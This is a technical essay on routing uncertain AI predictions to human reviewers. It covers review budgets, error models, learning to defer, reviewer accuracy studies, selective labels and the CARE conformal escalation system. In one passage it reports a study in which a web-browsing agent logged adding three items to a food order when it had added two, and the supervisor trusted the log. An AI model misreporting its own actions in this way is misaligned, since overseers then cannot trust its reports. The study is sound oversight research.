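### A fixed number of reviews

An organisation with a fixed team of reviewers can't simply escalate every case with more than a 7% chance of error. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 cases have a 20% chance of error and the other 800 have a 2% chance. The cost rule escalates the 200. A review budget of 5% covers only 50 of them, and each of the other 150 costs 20 on average instead of 7. This adds 1,950 to the total expected cost, a figure that can help the organisation decide whether to hire another reviewer. A budget of 30% covers all 200 and 100 of the safer cases, but reviewing a safer case costs 7 and skipping it costs 2 on average, so it is better to treat the budget as a maximum than to use all of it.

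When reviews are scarce, they should go to the cases where they prevent the most errors, which aren't always the cases where the predictor is most likely to be wrong. Suppose the predictor has a 50% chance of error on a blurred scan and the reviewer has a 45% chance. Reviewing 100 such scans prevents 5 errors on average, just above the 4 needed to justify the reviewer's time. Reviewing 100 clear scans, where the chances are 20% and 2%, takes the same time and prevents 18.

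Claros Olivares writes the budget rule as a constrained problem. With a score $s(x)$, a threshold $\eta$ and a budget $\rho$, the aim is to choose the score and the threshold that minimise the loss on the cases nobody reviews:

$$\min_{s,\,\eta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[L\cdot \mathbf{1}\{s(x)\le\eta\}\big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad P\big(s(x)>\eta\big)\le\rho$$

Here $L$ is the predictor's loss, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 for a case below the threshold and 0 otherwise. He notes that for each budget, there is some penalty per review that would make the cost rule select the same cases. In his version, that penalty is the reviewer's expected loss, which he treats as unknown but equal for all cases.

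### When uncertainty should count

The posterior variance doesn't appear in the cost rule. Suppose the predictor's error rate is known to be 10% on one kind of case and is equally likely to be 0% or 20% on another. The next case of either kind has a 10% chance of error, so if a mistake costs 100, the expected cost is 10. For a single decision, an organisation that cares only about average cost needs just the error probability averaged over the uncertainty, and it would need some other reason to give the variance extra weight.

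One possible reason is that the organisation can't tolerate a very large number of mistakes. Over 1,000 cases, a known rate of 10% produces about 100 mistakes, give or take 10. The uncertain rate produces either none or about 200.

Another is the value of learning the error rate. Suppose the rate is equally likely to be 0% or 10%, and 1,000 such cases are coming. The average is 5%, so the cost rule would skip every review, at an expected cost of 5 per case. Knowing the true rate would cut this to 3.5, because the organisation would pay nothing at 0% and 7 for a review at 10%. Reviewing the first 100 cases costs an extra 200 on average. The reviewers would disagree with the predictor about 3 times if the rate is 0% and about 12 times if it is 10%, which is usually enough to tell the two apart. Knowing the rate would then save about 1,350 on the remaining 900 cases.

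The last reason is distrust of the error model's estimates far from all the records. At $x=4$ in the two-residual example, the cost rule would rely on an estimate of 0.01 that has hardly any evidence behind it.

A simple way to give weight to the variance is to add a multiple $\gamma$ of the posterior standard deviation to the posterior mean:

$$s_\gamma(x) = \bar f(x) + \gamma\sqrt{v(x)}$$

This is an *upper confidence bound*. If we treat the two residuals as losses, the well-recorded input $x=1$ has a mean of 0.88 and a standard deviation of 0.30, and the unfamiliar input $x=4$ has 0.01 and 1.00. With $\gamma=1$ their scores are 1.18 and 1.01, so $x=1$ goes to the reviewer first. With $\gamma=2$ they are 1.47 and 2.01, and the order reverses. Someone has to choose $\gamma$. The score is no longer an expected loss, so it can rank cases but can't meaningfully be compared with a threshold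 such as 7%.

### Tuning the score on validation data

In his master's thesis at the University of Delaware, Claros Olivares chooses $\gamma$ from data. He records the predictor's loss on every training case and fits a Gaussian process with a prior mean of zero to these losses. His formulas leave out the noise variance, so the fitted surface passes through every recorded loss, including those due purely to chance.

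The algorithm chooses the multiple, $\gamma$, and the threshold using a separate validation set. It tries 30 values of $\gamma$ between 0 and 3. For each, it scores the validation cases and sets the threshold so that the share of cases above it matches the budget. It is meant to keep the pair that leaves the least loss among the cases below the threshold. The printed pseudocode instead compares the loss among the flagged cases, which would select the worst multiple, but this looks like a misprint because the surrounding text describes the opposite. In deployment, any new case with a score above the threshold goes to a person.

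The thesis tests the rule on seven classification and two regression datasets, with 400 to 60,000 cases each, five folds per dataset and budgets of 1%, 5%, 10%, 15% and 20%. For the classifiers, it compares the rule with escalating the cases where the predictor is least confident, measured by margin or entropy. The table shows the median percentage of the predictor's mistakes that were among the escalated test cases at a 10% budget. Besides the predictor's output, the error model was given the raw inputs on the first three datasets and the network's internal features on the other four.

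| Dataset and predictor | Confidence measure | Error model | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social Network Ads, support vector machine | Margin | 41.7 | 20.0 |
| Social Network Ads, Gaussian process classifier | Entropy | 20.8 | 37.5 |
| Pima diabetes, neural network | Margin | 24.0 | 19.1 |
| Pima diabetes, neural network | Entropy | 26.2 | 22.5 |
| Deaths in intensive care, neural network | Margin | 32.0 | 31.2 |
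| Deaths in intensive care, neural network | Entropy | 29.9 | 34.3 |
| German credit, neural network | Margin | 15.2 | 13.6 |
| German credit, neural network | Entropy | 21.1 | 17.5 |
| IMDB film reviews, recurrent network | Margin | 27.9 | 24.1 |
| IMDB film reviews, recurrent network | Entropy | 28.3 | 28.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST clothing images, convolutional network | Entropy | 45.6 | 39.6 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, convolutional network | Entropy | 18.7 | 16.8 |

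The error model caught more mistakes in ten of the twelve comparisons, mostly by a few percentage points. Random selection would catch about 10%, so both methods did better than chance. The low figures for CIFAR-10 may reflect the small review budget rather than poor selection, because reviewing 10% of cases can catch at most a third of the mistakes of a predictor that errs 30% of the time.

The error model's features mattered more than the choice between an error model and entropy. On Fashion-MNIST, an error model given only the pixels caught 28.2% of mistakes at the same budget, while entropy caught 43.0%. Adding the predictor's output to the pixels raised the error model's share to 45.0%.

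The threshold comes from validation data, so the share of new cases above it can differ from the budget. On the image and film datasets, the median share stayed within about a percentage point of the target. On the Pima data, the error model escalated 12% of cases instead of 10%, so extra reviews may explain part of its lead there. On Boston house prices, which has about 500 cases, the escalated share in one experiment with a 20% budget varied from 14% to 31% across folds, which a real review team might not be able to handle.

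The gains on the regression datasets were modest, and there was no other score to compare them with. For a linear model of wine quality with a 10% budget, an error model given only the inputs escalated 14% of test cases, which accounted for 19.9% of the total absolute error. The average error of the escalated cases was therefore only 1.4 times the overall average.

The thesis's main claim is that the error model catches the predictor's confident mistakes. It supports this with the eight test images that each method ranked highest. For Fashion-MNIST, some of the error model's picks were mistakes with low entropy. For CIFAR-10, its picks followed entropy more closely. These examples show that the method can catch confident mistakes, but eight images are too few to show how often it does. The error model's top choices on Fashion-MNIST were worse than entropy's overall, catching only 3.6% of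 the mistakes at a 1% budget, compared with 7.2% for entropy.

The thesis also reports the overlap between the two selections as a Jaccard index, which is the number of cases chosen by both methods divided by the number chosen by either. At the 1% budget the index is 0.98, but selections that similar couldn't differ by a factor of two in the mistakes they catch. Most likely, the calculation also counted cases that neither method chose. Two 1% selections with no cases in common would then score exactly 0.98, because both leave out the same 98% of cases. If this is right, the error model and entropy chose very different cases, which supports the claim about confident mistakes but undermines the thesis's conclusion that the error model's choices resemble entropy's more than the margin's.

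### Perfect reviewers, discarded folds and familiar validation cases

In all these results, a mistake counts as fixed once it reaches a reviewer. Suppose a predictor makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 cases, and the 100 escalated cases contain 46 of them, roughly the proportion for Fashion-MNIST. Perfect reviewers leave 54 mistakes. Reviewers who get 3% of the escalated cases wrong leave 57, and reviewers who get 30% wrong leave 84. The thesis's theory allows for imperfect reviewers only if their accuracy doesn't depend on which cases they receive. This assumption is hard to accept because an error model is designed to send them unusual and difficult cases.

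The published figures also leave out some failures. For each fold, Claros Olivares tests whether the selection on the validation data is better than chance. If the median p-value over the five folds is below 0.05, he drops the folds that failed and summarises the rest. Otherwise he discards the whole experiment. All the discarded experiments had budgets of 1% or 5%. This procedure can reasonably be defended, because an organisation could run the same test before deployment and decline to use an error model that fails. The test also uses validation data, so it doesn't select folds by their final results. But the figures only show how the method performs after passing the test, and someone planning a project would also want to know how often it fails the test.

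The Gaussian process learns only from training losses, which can understate a flexible predictor's errors. The threshold and the multiple are chosen using validation data, but this doesn't correct the error surface itself.

The choice of $\gamma$ is a less obvious weakness. Ordinary validation cases come from the same population as the training cases, so most of them lie close to recorded losses and have similar posterior variances. Changing $\gamma$ then barely changes the ranking, which gives the algorithm little basis for choosing a value that would catch unfamiliar inputs. A kind of case that appears once in 10,000 may not even be in the validation set. The thesis doesn't report which values of $\gamma$ the algorithm chose, so its results don't show whether the variance helped.

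Trying 30 multiples can also overfit a small validation set. For the Gaussian process classifier on Social Network Ads, the selected rule caught 39.6% of mistakes in the validation data but only 20.8% in the test data. On Fashion-MNIST the two figures were nearly equal. Choosing $\gamma$ using cases deliberately unlike the record, or reserving some reviews for the cases with the highest variance, would protect better against unfamiliar inputs.

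### Learning to defer

*Learning to defer*, a branch of machine learning, directly accounts for the reviewer's mistakes. According to *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025), in 2016 Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri pioneered training a predictor together with a rule for handing cases over. In 2018, Madras and colleagues added the human's decisions to the loss function.

De, Okati and colleagues (2019), in *Regression Under Human Assistance*, give a version for linear regression. Each training case $i$ has a human error $c_i$, and at most $n$ cases can go to people. The algorithm chooses the set $S$ of human cases together with the predictor's weights $\mathbf{w}$ in order to minimise

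$$\sum_{i\in S} c_i \;+\; \sum_{j\notin S}\Big[(y_j-\mathbf{x}_j^\top\mathbf{w})^2+\lambda\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert^2\Big]$$

The first sum is the people's error and the second is the machine's, with a penalty $\lambda$ on large weights. The predictor doesn't have to fit the cases in $S$. If most patients follow a straight line and a small group follows a different pattern, an ordinary regression tilts the line towards the small group and fits everyone else a little worse. Handing that group to doctors lets the line fit the remaining patients better, which isn't possible if the predictor is frozen.

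Finding the best set is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large instance in a reasonable time. De and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a greedy algorithm that adds one case at a time to $S$ comes within a guaranteed factor of the best value. In tests on medical diagnosis and content moderation, the algorithm assigned people the cases where the machine's error would have been highest. The error on a new case is unknown, so another model has to learn from the training cases whether a person or the machine should handle it.

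An organisation can borrow part of this approach without retraining its predictor. A second error model, fitted to reviewers' mistakes, would estimate $q(x)$ for each input, and the cost rule could then compare the two estimates. Fitting this model requires cases with both a reviewer's answer and a reliable true answer, which are hard to collect when the true answers usually come from reviewers. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) notes that most work on learning to defer assumes this information is available, and presents a method that limits how often experts are consulted during training. Reviewers' error rates may also change over time. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) addresses this problem and cites another 2026 paper on reviewers' fatigue.

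### How well people find errors

Escalation can give a person one of two jobs. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes *handover*, where a person takes over from the system, from *error detection*, where a person judges the system's output and decides whether to override it. A single error rate $q$ fits handover, since the person works on the case alone. It can be inadequate for error detection, because a reviewer who sees the output may be excellent at approving right answers but poor at catching wrong ones.

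Let $m$ be the chance that a case is still wrong after review when the predictor was wrong, and $o$ the chance that the reviewer replaces a right answer with a wrong one. A reviewed case is then wrong with probability $p\,m+(1-p)\,o$. Putting this in place of $q$ in the cost rule and solving for $p$ gives

$$p(x) > \frac{r/C+o}{1-m+o}$$

When $m$ and $o$ are both 3%, the threshold is the original 7%. If reviewers still overturn 3% of right answers but miss half of the wrong ones, it rises to 13%.

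Recent studies suggest that reviewers could realistically miss half of the errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked AI ratings of teaching videos, some of which contained planted errors. They detected 29% of the errors when the rating was 2 points off, 41% at 3 points and 55% at 4. If reviewers fixed every error they noticed and overturned 3% of right answers, the threshold would be 12% at a detection rate of 55% and 22% at a rate of 29%. The experts rarely changed their own ratings after seeing the AI's (17% of the time when the AI was right and 21% when it was wrong), so the errors didn't often sway them.

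Radiologists did worse in an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes. Twenty-seven radiologists classified 50 mammograms with suggestions presented as coming from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers classified 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. With the same costs and 3% of right answers overturned, the threshold would be about 31% for the inexperienced readers and 14% for the very experienced ones. The suggestions were simulated and the error rate was high, so these figures shouldn't be taken as estimates for a real clinic, but they show how much the threshold can differ between reviewers.

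Cases that are hard for the machine can be even harder for people. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5-mini with more than 420 online participants on questions about knowledge, facts, long texts and deception. On 952 test questions, the model alone was right 68.9% of the time, and sending its low-confidence answers to people raised this to 69.3%. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, so even perfect routing would have reached at most about 78%. The model's confidence was also a poor way to find those questions.

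In one study, on the questions where the model was least confident, it was right 37.7% of the time and people working alone were right 28.4% of the time. An error model that correctly predicted a 62% chance of error would have ranked these cases first for human review, but sending them to people working alone would have lowered accuracy. Showing people the model's two most likely answers raised their accuracy to 38.3%, which beat the model by less than one question out of the 122 tested. Most of the improvement came from questions where the suggestions helped people reach the right answer, and there was no significant improvement where the AI was wrong. The participants weren't specialists, and better-matched reviewers might do much better, but these results are a clear reason not to rank cases by the predictor's error alone.

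Reviewing the work of AI agents is harder still, because a mistake can occur at any of many steps. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 employees of a large technology firm to supervise a web-browsing agent. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong result. In another task, the agent logged that it had added three items to a food order when it had added two, and the participant believed the log.

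The researchers then designed an interface that states the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Another 12 participants found errors faster with it, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. An organisation that measured only review time would have counted the interface as a success. With so few participants, the size of these effects is uncertain.

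People can also trust a system too little. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answered quiz questions with AI help. They failed to adopt correct advice in 3.9% of the cases where it could have helped. When they started with a right answer, they switched to a wrong one 1.7% of the time. A reviewer who rejects good outputs raises $o$, which also raises the threshold for escalation.

The reviewers' skill can matter as much as the quality of the flags. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates reviews of US food benefits. In the main scenario, the AI flags 80% of the errors it could detect, and reviewers correct 80% of the real errors among the flagged cases. With either figure lowered to 60%, 17 jurisdictions reached the target when people reviewed only flagged cases. When ordinary reviews of unflagged cases continued, 25 jurisdictions reached the target with the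 lower flagging rate and 24 with the lower correction rate. The ordinary reviews found errors the AI had missed, including some it could never have detected.

### Showing reviewers the estimated error

An organisation that has an error estimate for every case could show reviewers the estimates. This might direct their attention to the right places, or it might persuade them that a case is fine before they have looked at it properly. There is little direct evidence yet on either effect.

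The closest study is *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, in which nine physicians judged AI outlines of diseased tissue on scans, with and without information about the AI's uncertainty. With the uncertainty information, their average trust rose from 3.2 to 3.8 on a five-point scale, and their review time fell from 45 to 39 seconds. Neither number measures whether they caught more errors. Higher trust and faster reviews are good if the outlines were right, but worrying if the physicians were accepting wrong ones.

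Studies of other AI outputs suggest that confidence is easier to change than accuracy. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Proximal Early Caries Lesion Detection*, AI support made readers of dental X-rays more confident in both their correct and their incorrect assessments. Confidence became a weaker sign of being right among students and general dentists, while specialist radiologists' confidence still differed more clearly between correct and incorrect assessments. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents changed their confidence in 19.2% of mammogram readings after seeing the AI's output, but changed their classification in only 9.7%. The study had no control group that read the images twice without AI, so some of the added confidence may have come from a second look.

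Experienced reviewers may be less likely to follow a wrong estimate. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, 20 radiology residents saw AI estimates of cancer risk in breast images, some of them wrong. The odds that an advanced resident would follow a wrong estimate were about a tenth of the odds for a beginner. The estimates were of the patient's risk rather than the AI's error, but a reviewer could defer to a low error estimate in much the same way.

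A cautious design would have the reviewer record an answer before seeing the predictor's output or its estimated error. This takes more time per case, so $r$ goes up, but it keeps a misleading output from influencing the first answer. It also makes it possible to measure the reviewer's own error rate on cases where the truth later becomes known, and the cost rule can't give a sensible threshold without it.

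## Learning from reviews while limiting the error rate

Each review adds a record to the error model and so changes the estimates for similar cases. Suppose a reviewer finds a residual $r$ at input $x_*$. With the kernel settings fixed, the posterior mean at any input $x$ becomes

$$\bar f_{\text{new}}(x) = \bar f(x) + \frac{c(x,x_*)}{v(x_*)+\sigma^2}\,\big(r-\bar f(x_*)\big)$$

The last factor is the surprise, the difference between the residual the reviewer found and the one the model predicted. The fraction sets how much of the surprise carries over to $x$. Its numerator $c(x,x_*)$ is the posterior covariance, which measures how closely the errors at the two inputs are still related given the model's existing records.

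The table shows what happens in the two-residual example if a reviewer checks the case at $x=4$ and finds a residual of 2.0.

| Input $x$ | Estimate before the review | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 1.82 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 1.10 |

The estimate at $x=5$ rises to 1.10 although nobody has checked a case there. If the reviewer had found a residual of 0.01, the estimates would have stayed the same, but the posterior variance at $x=5$ would still have fallen from 1.00 to 0.67.

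### Why reviewed cases mislead

Reviewers' answers exist only for the cases that someone chose to review. This is *selective feedback*, usually called the selective labels problem in machine learning. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) credits Lakkaraju and colleagues with formalising it in 2017. Medical researchers have long known a closely related problem called verification bias. It arises when only some patients get the definitive test, and it can make estimates of a diagnostic method's accuracy wrong.

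Suppose a predictor gets 4% of 900 ordinary cases and 30% of 100 unusual cases wrong, for a total of 66 mistakes in 1,000 cases. Reviewers check all the unusual cases and 100 of the ordinary ones, and find 30 mistakes among the unusual cases and 4 among the ordinary ones. The error rate among the reviewed cases is 17%, while the true rate across all 1,000 cases is 6.6%.

An error model that can tell the two kinds of case apart will still estimate error rates of about 4% for one and 30% for the other. But a constant prior mean, which all cases share, would be close to 17% if fitted to these 200 reviews, and the model would then use that as its estimate for every unfamiliar input.

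Selective feedback also corrects the error model's overestimates sooner than its underestimates. If the model overestimates the error in some region, cases from that region go to reviewers, whose answers bring the estimate down. If it underestimates the error, reviewers don't see those cases, and the estimate stays too low. After long use, the wrong estimates that remain will therefore tend to be too optimistic.

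The problem is worse if the choice of cases depended on something nobody recorded. For example, doctors may order a definitive test because a patient looks ill, without noting this. Among patients with identical records, the tested ones are then sicker. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) points out that an analyst would have to adjust for the unrecorded factor as well, which is infeasible. An automatic escalation rule has an advantage because an organisation can log everything the rule used.

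### Weighting by the chance of review

The basic repair is to select cases partly at random, record each case's chance of review, and weight each answer by the inverse of that chance. Let $\pi(x_i)$ be the chance for case $i$, let $\xi_i$ be 1 if someone reviewed it and 0 otherwise, and let $L_i$ be the predictor's loss. The estimate of the average loss over $n$ cases is

$$\hat R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\xi_i}{\pi(x_i)}\,L_i$$

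The ratio $\xi_i/\pi(x_i)$ averages 1 over the random draw, so the estimate is right on average. In the example, the ordinary cases had a one-in-nine chance of review, so each of the 4 mistakes found among them counts nine times. Adding the 30 mistakes among the unusual cases gives 66, the true total.

Weighting can't correct for cases that had no chance of being reviewed, because the weighted sum contains none of them. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) notes that the data alone can't determine the average loss under selective labels, so an analyst needs further assumptions, such as that unreviewed cases resemble reviewed ones with the same features. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) warns that standard adjustments often fail even when the record contains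 every relevant factor. This can happen when some kinds of case have no labels at all.

Very small chances of review cause a different problem, which is that the estimated number of mistakes varies widely. If each of the 900 ordinary cases has a one in nine chance of review, the estimate has a standard deviation of 17 around the true 36. If the chance is 1%, the standard deviation is 60, because reviewers would find no mistakes about 70% of the time, and otherwise each mistake they found would count as 100.

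Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, reduce this variability in two ways. Their aim is to estimate a population average, such as the share of voters who approve of a president, when true answers are expensive. They start from the predictor's answers $f(X_i)$ for everyone and use the weighted reviews only to correct them:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left( f(X_i) + \big(Y_i-f(X_i)\big)\frac{\xi_i}{\pi(X_i)}\right)$$

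If the predictor is good, the large weights multiply small corrections. The optimal probability of reviewing a case is proportional to the square root of its expected squared error, which an error model can estimate. That estimate may be far too low, so Zrnic and Candès mix these probabilities with a uniform one. With a review budget of 10% and an even mix, every case has at least a 5% chance of review, so no weight exceeds 20.

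Targeted reviews can still do worse than random ones. In *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025) trained a predictor of presidential approval on a small dataset, and its uncertainty estimates were so poor that targeted sampling gave noisier results than uniform sampling. They then chose the mix of targeted and uniform sampling that minimised the variance under the worst plausible mistakes in the error estimates. In their survey example, this mix did better than either method alone.

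If every case has the same chance of review, the formula reduces to the one in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (PPI, 2023), which corrects the predictor's average using the errors in a random sample. This gives an unbiased estimate of the overall average, but a single average correction can't show where the predictor errs.

### CARE's model of the gap between human and AI judgments

*Careful Judge* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, preprint, October 2026) combines a Gaussian process error model with a limit on the overall error rate. Its system, CARE (calibrated adaptive rectification and escalation), makes yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a driving scenario is dangerous. CARE treats the AI model as a black box that supplies a probability of "yes" and a confidence. A Gaussian process corrects the probability. If the corrected answer is confident enough, CARE acts on it. Otherwise a person decides,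 and CARE adds their answer to the record.

The Gaussian process models the gap between the AI's probability $p_A(x)$ and the probability $p_H(x)$ that a person would say yes:

$$r(x) = g\big(p_H(x)\big) - g\big(p_A(x)\big)$$

The function $g$ maps probabilities from the range 0 to 1 onto the whole number line, so that no correction can produce a probability below 0 or above 1. One choice is the inverse of the cumulative normal curve $\Phi$, which gives the probit model. A correction of +0.5 on this scale raises a probability of 50% to 69%, but raises 98% only to 99.5%.

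The prior has a linear mean and a kernel with two parts:

$$r \sim \mathcal{GP}\Big(x^\top\beta,\;\; \tau^2\big(\rho\,k_\phi(x,x') + (1-\rho)\,k_A(x,x')\big)\Big)$$

The linear mean captures a broad bias, such as an AI being too cautious about long videos. The kernel $k_\phi$ links similar inputs, so one human answer can correct the AI's judgments on neighbouring cases. The kernel $k_A$ represents the AI's own estimate of its uncertainty. In its simplest form, it gives each case a separate variance based on the AI's confidence and does not link cases. The weight $\rho$ balances the two kernels, and fitting it to human answers shows how informative the AI's confidence is. If $\tau$ is zero, only the linear correction remains. Zhang and colleagues use a linear corrector of this kind, which they call PPI, as a baseline.

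Because human answers are yes or no, CARE uses expectation propagation or the Laplace approximation when it refits the model at checkpoints. In the experiments, the checkpoints came after 32 new answers, then 64, 128 and so on up to 2,048. Between checkpoints, CARE keeps the prior fixed and processes each answer once, replacing the exact posterior with a Gaussian that has the same mean and variance. For the probit model, this update needs only simple arithmetic.

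Suppose the AI gives each of three cases a 20% chance of being a hazard, and the gap has a prior mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Averaging over that uncertainty raises each probability to 28%. A person then reviews the first case. The table shows the corrected probabilities after the update, which uses a squared exponential kernel.

| Case | Before | If the person says "hazard" | If the person says "no hazard" |
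|---|---|---|---|
| The reviewed input | 28% | 50% | 19% |
| One length-scale away | 28% | 41% | 23% |
| Three length-scales away | 28% | 28% | 28% |

The unexpected answer has the larger effect. The first column of results also shows the limits of learning from single answers. After a person has said that a case is a hazard, the model still assigns an identical case only an even chance of being one, because one yes is weak evidence about a probability.

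The new confidence also comes from the corrected probability $p$: it is the larger of $p$ and $1-p$. At $p = 28\%$, the system would output "no hazard" with 72% confidence. After the unexpected answer, its confidence on the neighbouring case falls to 59%, so a person is more likely to see that case.

### Conformal prediction and what it guarantees

This confidence could still be badly wrong, for example because the kernel is unsuitable. CARE therefore adds a check based on *conformal prediction*, which Vovk and collaborators developed over several decades, according to *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021). *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that the technique turns a predictor's output into a set of possible answers that contains the true one with a chosen probability. This holds however bad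 the predictor is, but the sets are larger when the predictor is bad.

In the simplest version, the analyst gives each held-out case a *nonconformity score*, which is high if the true answer was unlikely according to the predictor. One such score is 1 minus the probability that the predictor gave to the true answer. Suppose there are 99 held-out cases and the target error rate is 5%. If a new case comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking (ignoring ties). The true answer therefore has a 95% chance of scoring no higher than the 95th-lowest held-out score. The prediction set contains every answer scoring no higher than this cutoff. For a yes-or-no question, a system can act when the set contains one answer and ask a person when it contains both.

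The 5% is an average over all new cases, so error rates of 2% on 900 cases and 32% on the other 100 would meet the target exactly. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, stress that many users want to know whether a prediction is valid for a given individual, but that an exact guarantee of this kind is impossible without assumptions about the data. *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) offers intermediate guarantees for a class of groups or patterns that the analyst chooses, and warns that relying only on the average can have serious consequences in high-stakes decisions.

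CARE's average also includes the cases that people review, which count as correct. If people review 90% of cases, a 5% overall error rate allows half of the automatic decisions to be wrong. *Online selective conformal inference* (2025) illustrates this problem with a classifier whose error rate was acceptable over all cases but too high among those where the prediction set contained a single class.

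*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) instead limits the error rate among the automatic decisions. The method uses language models to judge which of two texts people would prefer. It starts with a very strict confidence threshold and relaxes it as long as an upper bound on the rate of disagreement with people stays below the target. With 500 human judgments for calibration and a target of 90% agreement, the language models decided 55.7% of comparisons between summaries and met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 runs. The threshold then stays fixed, so answers to later escalated cases don't improve the judge.

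### Calibrating with selected answers

CARE can't use the simplest version of conformal prediction, because its human answers come mostly from difficult cases and its model changes with every answer. Setting some answers aside for calibration would also leave fewer to learn from.

CARE uses every answer for both purposes through a form of cross-validation, in which several copies of the Gaussian process each score a case they haven't learned from. The score is zero if the copy's answer is right and equals the copy's confidence if the answer is wrong, so confident mistakes score highest.

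CARE weights each held-out case by how plausibly it could have arrived in the new case's place. To measure this, it swaps the two cases in the history, reruns the learning and review steps, and computes the probability of the logged review decisions. If the review rule never changes, the weights are proportional to $1/\pi(x)$, as in the earlier formula. Between checkpoints, the copies learn from the same new answers as the main model, and CARE updates the weights without rerunning the history.

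The threshold for acting on an answer, with a target error rate $\epsilon$, is

$$\lambda_t(x) = \text{Quantile}_{(1-\epsilon/2)/W}\big(\text{weighted scores of the agreeing copies}\big) + \gamma$$

Here $W$ is the share of the weight held by copies that give the same answer as the main model. With a 5% target and complete agreement, the quantile is the confidence level above which mistakes make up no more than 2.5% of the weight. If the copies that disagree together hold more than 2.5% of the weight, no threshold is high enough, and the case goes to a person. The extra term $\gamma$ is the largest amount by which the main model is more confident than an agreeing copy, and is never less than zero.

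The target appears as $\epsilon/2$ because the scores come from different copies, which weakens the simple ranking argument. The proof compares the cases in pairs, new one included. A copy trained on neither case scores both, and the higher score wins. Call a case strange if it beats opponents with at least $1-\epsilon/2$ of the weight, and let $u$ be the total weight of the strange cases. Their weighted wins add up to at least $u(1-\epsilon/2)$. But they can win at most $u(1-u)$ against ordinary cases and at most $u^2/2$ against each other, since each pair has only one winner. So

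$$u\left(1-\frac{\epsilon}{2}\right) \le u - \frac{u^2}{2}, \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad u\le\epsilon$$

The new case is strange with probability $u$, which is also the chance that the check rejects its true answer.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that at any given time step, the chance of a wrong final decision is at most $\epsilon$, however poor the Gaussian process is. This chance is an average over possible histories, so a limit of 5% would allow one deployment in ten to have an error rate of 30% if the others had 2%. Xu, Karampatziakis and Mineiro (2024), in *Active, anytime-valid risk controlling prediction sets*, prove a stronger result for a related problem. With a chosen probability, such as 95%, a single deployment stays within the limit at every time step. Their method also selects cases for labelling at random, with a minimum chance of selection for every case.

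### Results on four datasets

Zhang and colleagues tested CARE on four tasks, each with ten random trials:

- **Driving (nuPlan).** The task was to predict whether a scenario would bring a car within one second of a collision. A cheap simulation that doesn't feed the car's actions back into the scene played the AI, and a fuller simulation that does played the human reviewer. Each trial had 10,000 scenarios.
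- **Hate speech (HateBench).** Eight existing detectors classified 7,054 texts written by language models, with human annotations as the reviewers' answers.
- **Workplace hazards (iSafetyBench).** A small vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-2B, judged 1,100 video clips.
- **Robot instructions (ASIMOV).** The same model decided whether a robot should carry out each of 1,437 instructions immediately.

One baseline only calibrates a threshold on the AI's own confidence. Zhang and colleagues attribute it to Jung and colleagues but implement it with conformal prediction. Another, static CARE, fits and calibrates the Gaussian process once and doesn't update it afterwards. Both need a batch of labelled cases in advance, which was 20% of the stream for driving and robot instructions and 10% for the other two. For a 5% error target, the table gives CARE's final error rate and the percentage of all cases,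 including this batch, that needed a human answer.

| Dataset | Calibrated escalation | Static CARE | CARE | CARE's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 50.3 | 45.8 | 26.6 | 4.36 |
| Hate speech (Perspective detector) | 54.0 | 28.3 | 21.5 | 3.71 |
| Workplace hazards | 57.1 | 26.7 | 21.7 | 3.79 |
| Robot instructions | 90.5 | 60.3 | 50.8 | 4.76 |

CARE needed the fewest human answers on every dataset. Its error rates count reviewed cases as correct, so the rates among automatic decisions are higher, at about 5.9% for driving and 9.7% for robot instructions.

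The gaps between methods also depend on how far each one's error rate fell below the target. On the driving data, calibrated escalation had an error rate of 3.20% and static CARE 2.48%, so both used extra human answers to be safer than the target required. Both also needed fewer answers when the advance batch was 10% instead of 20%. Interpolation between the published results for the smaller batch suggests that, at CARE's error rate of 4.36%, calibrated escalation would need human answers for about 41% of cases and static CARE for about 31.5%. CARE still needs the fewest, at 26.6%, but by a smaller margin. However, an operator doesn't know the error rate in advance, so a method that comes close to its target without that information has a real advantage.

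CARE needed fewer reviews as it learned. On the driving data, it escalated 43.8% of the first 1,000 scenarios and 25.6% of the last 1,000, while the error rate of its corrected predictions, measured before review, fell from 13.1% to 8.6%.

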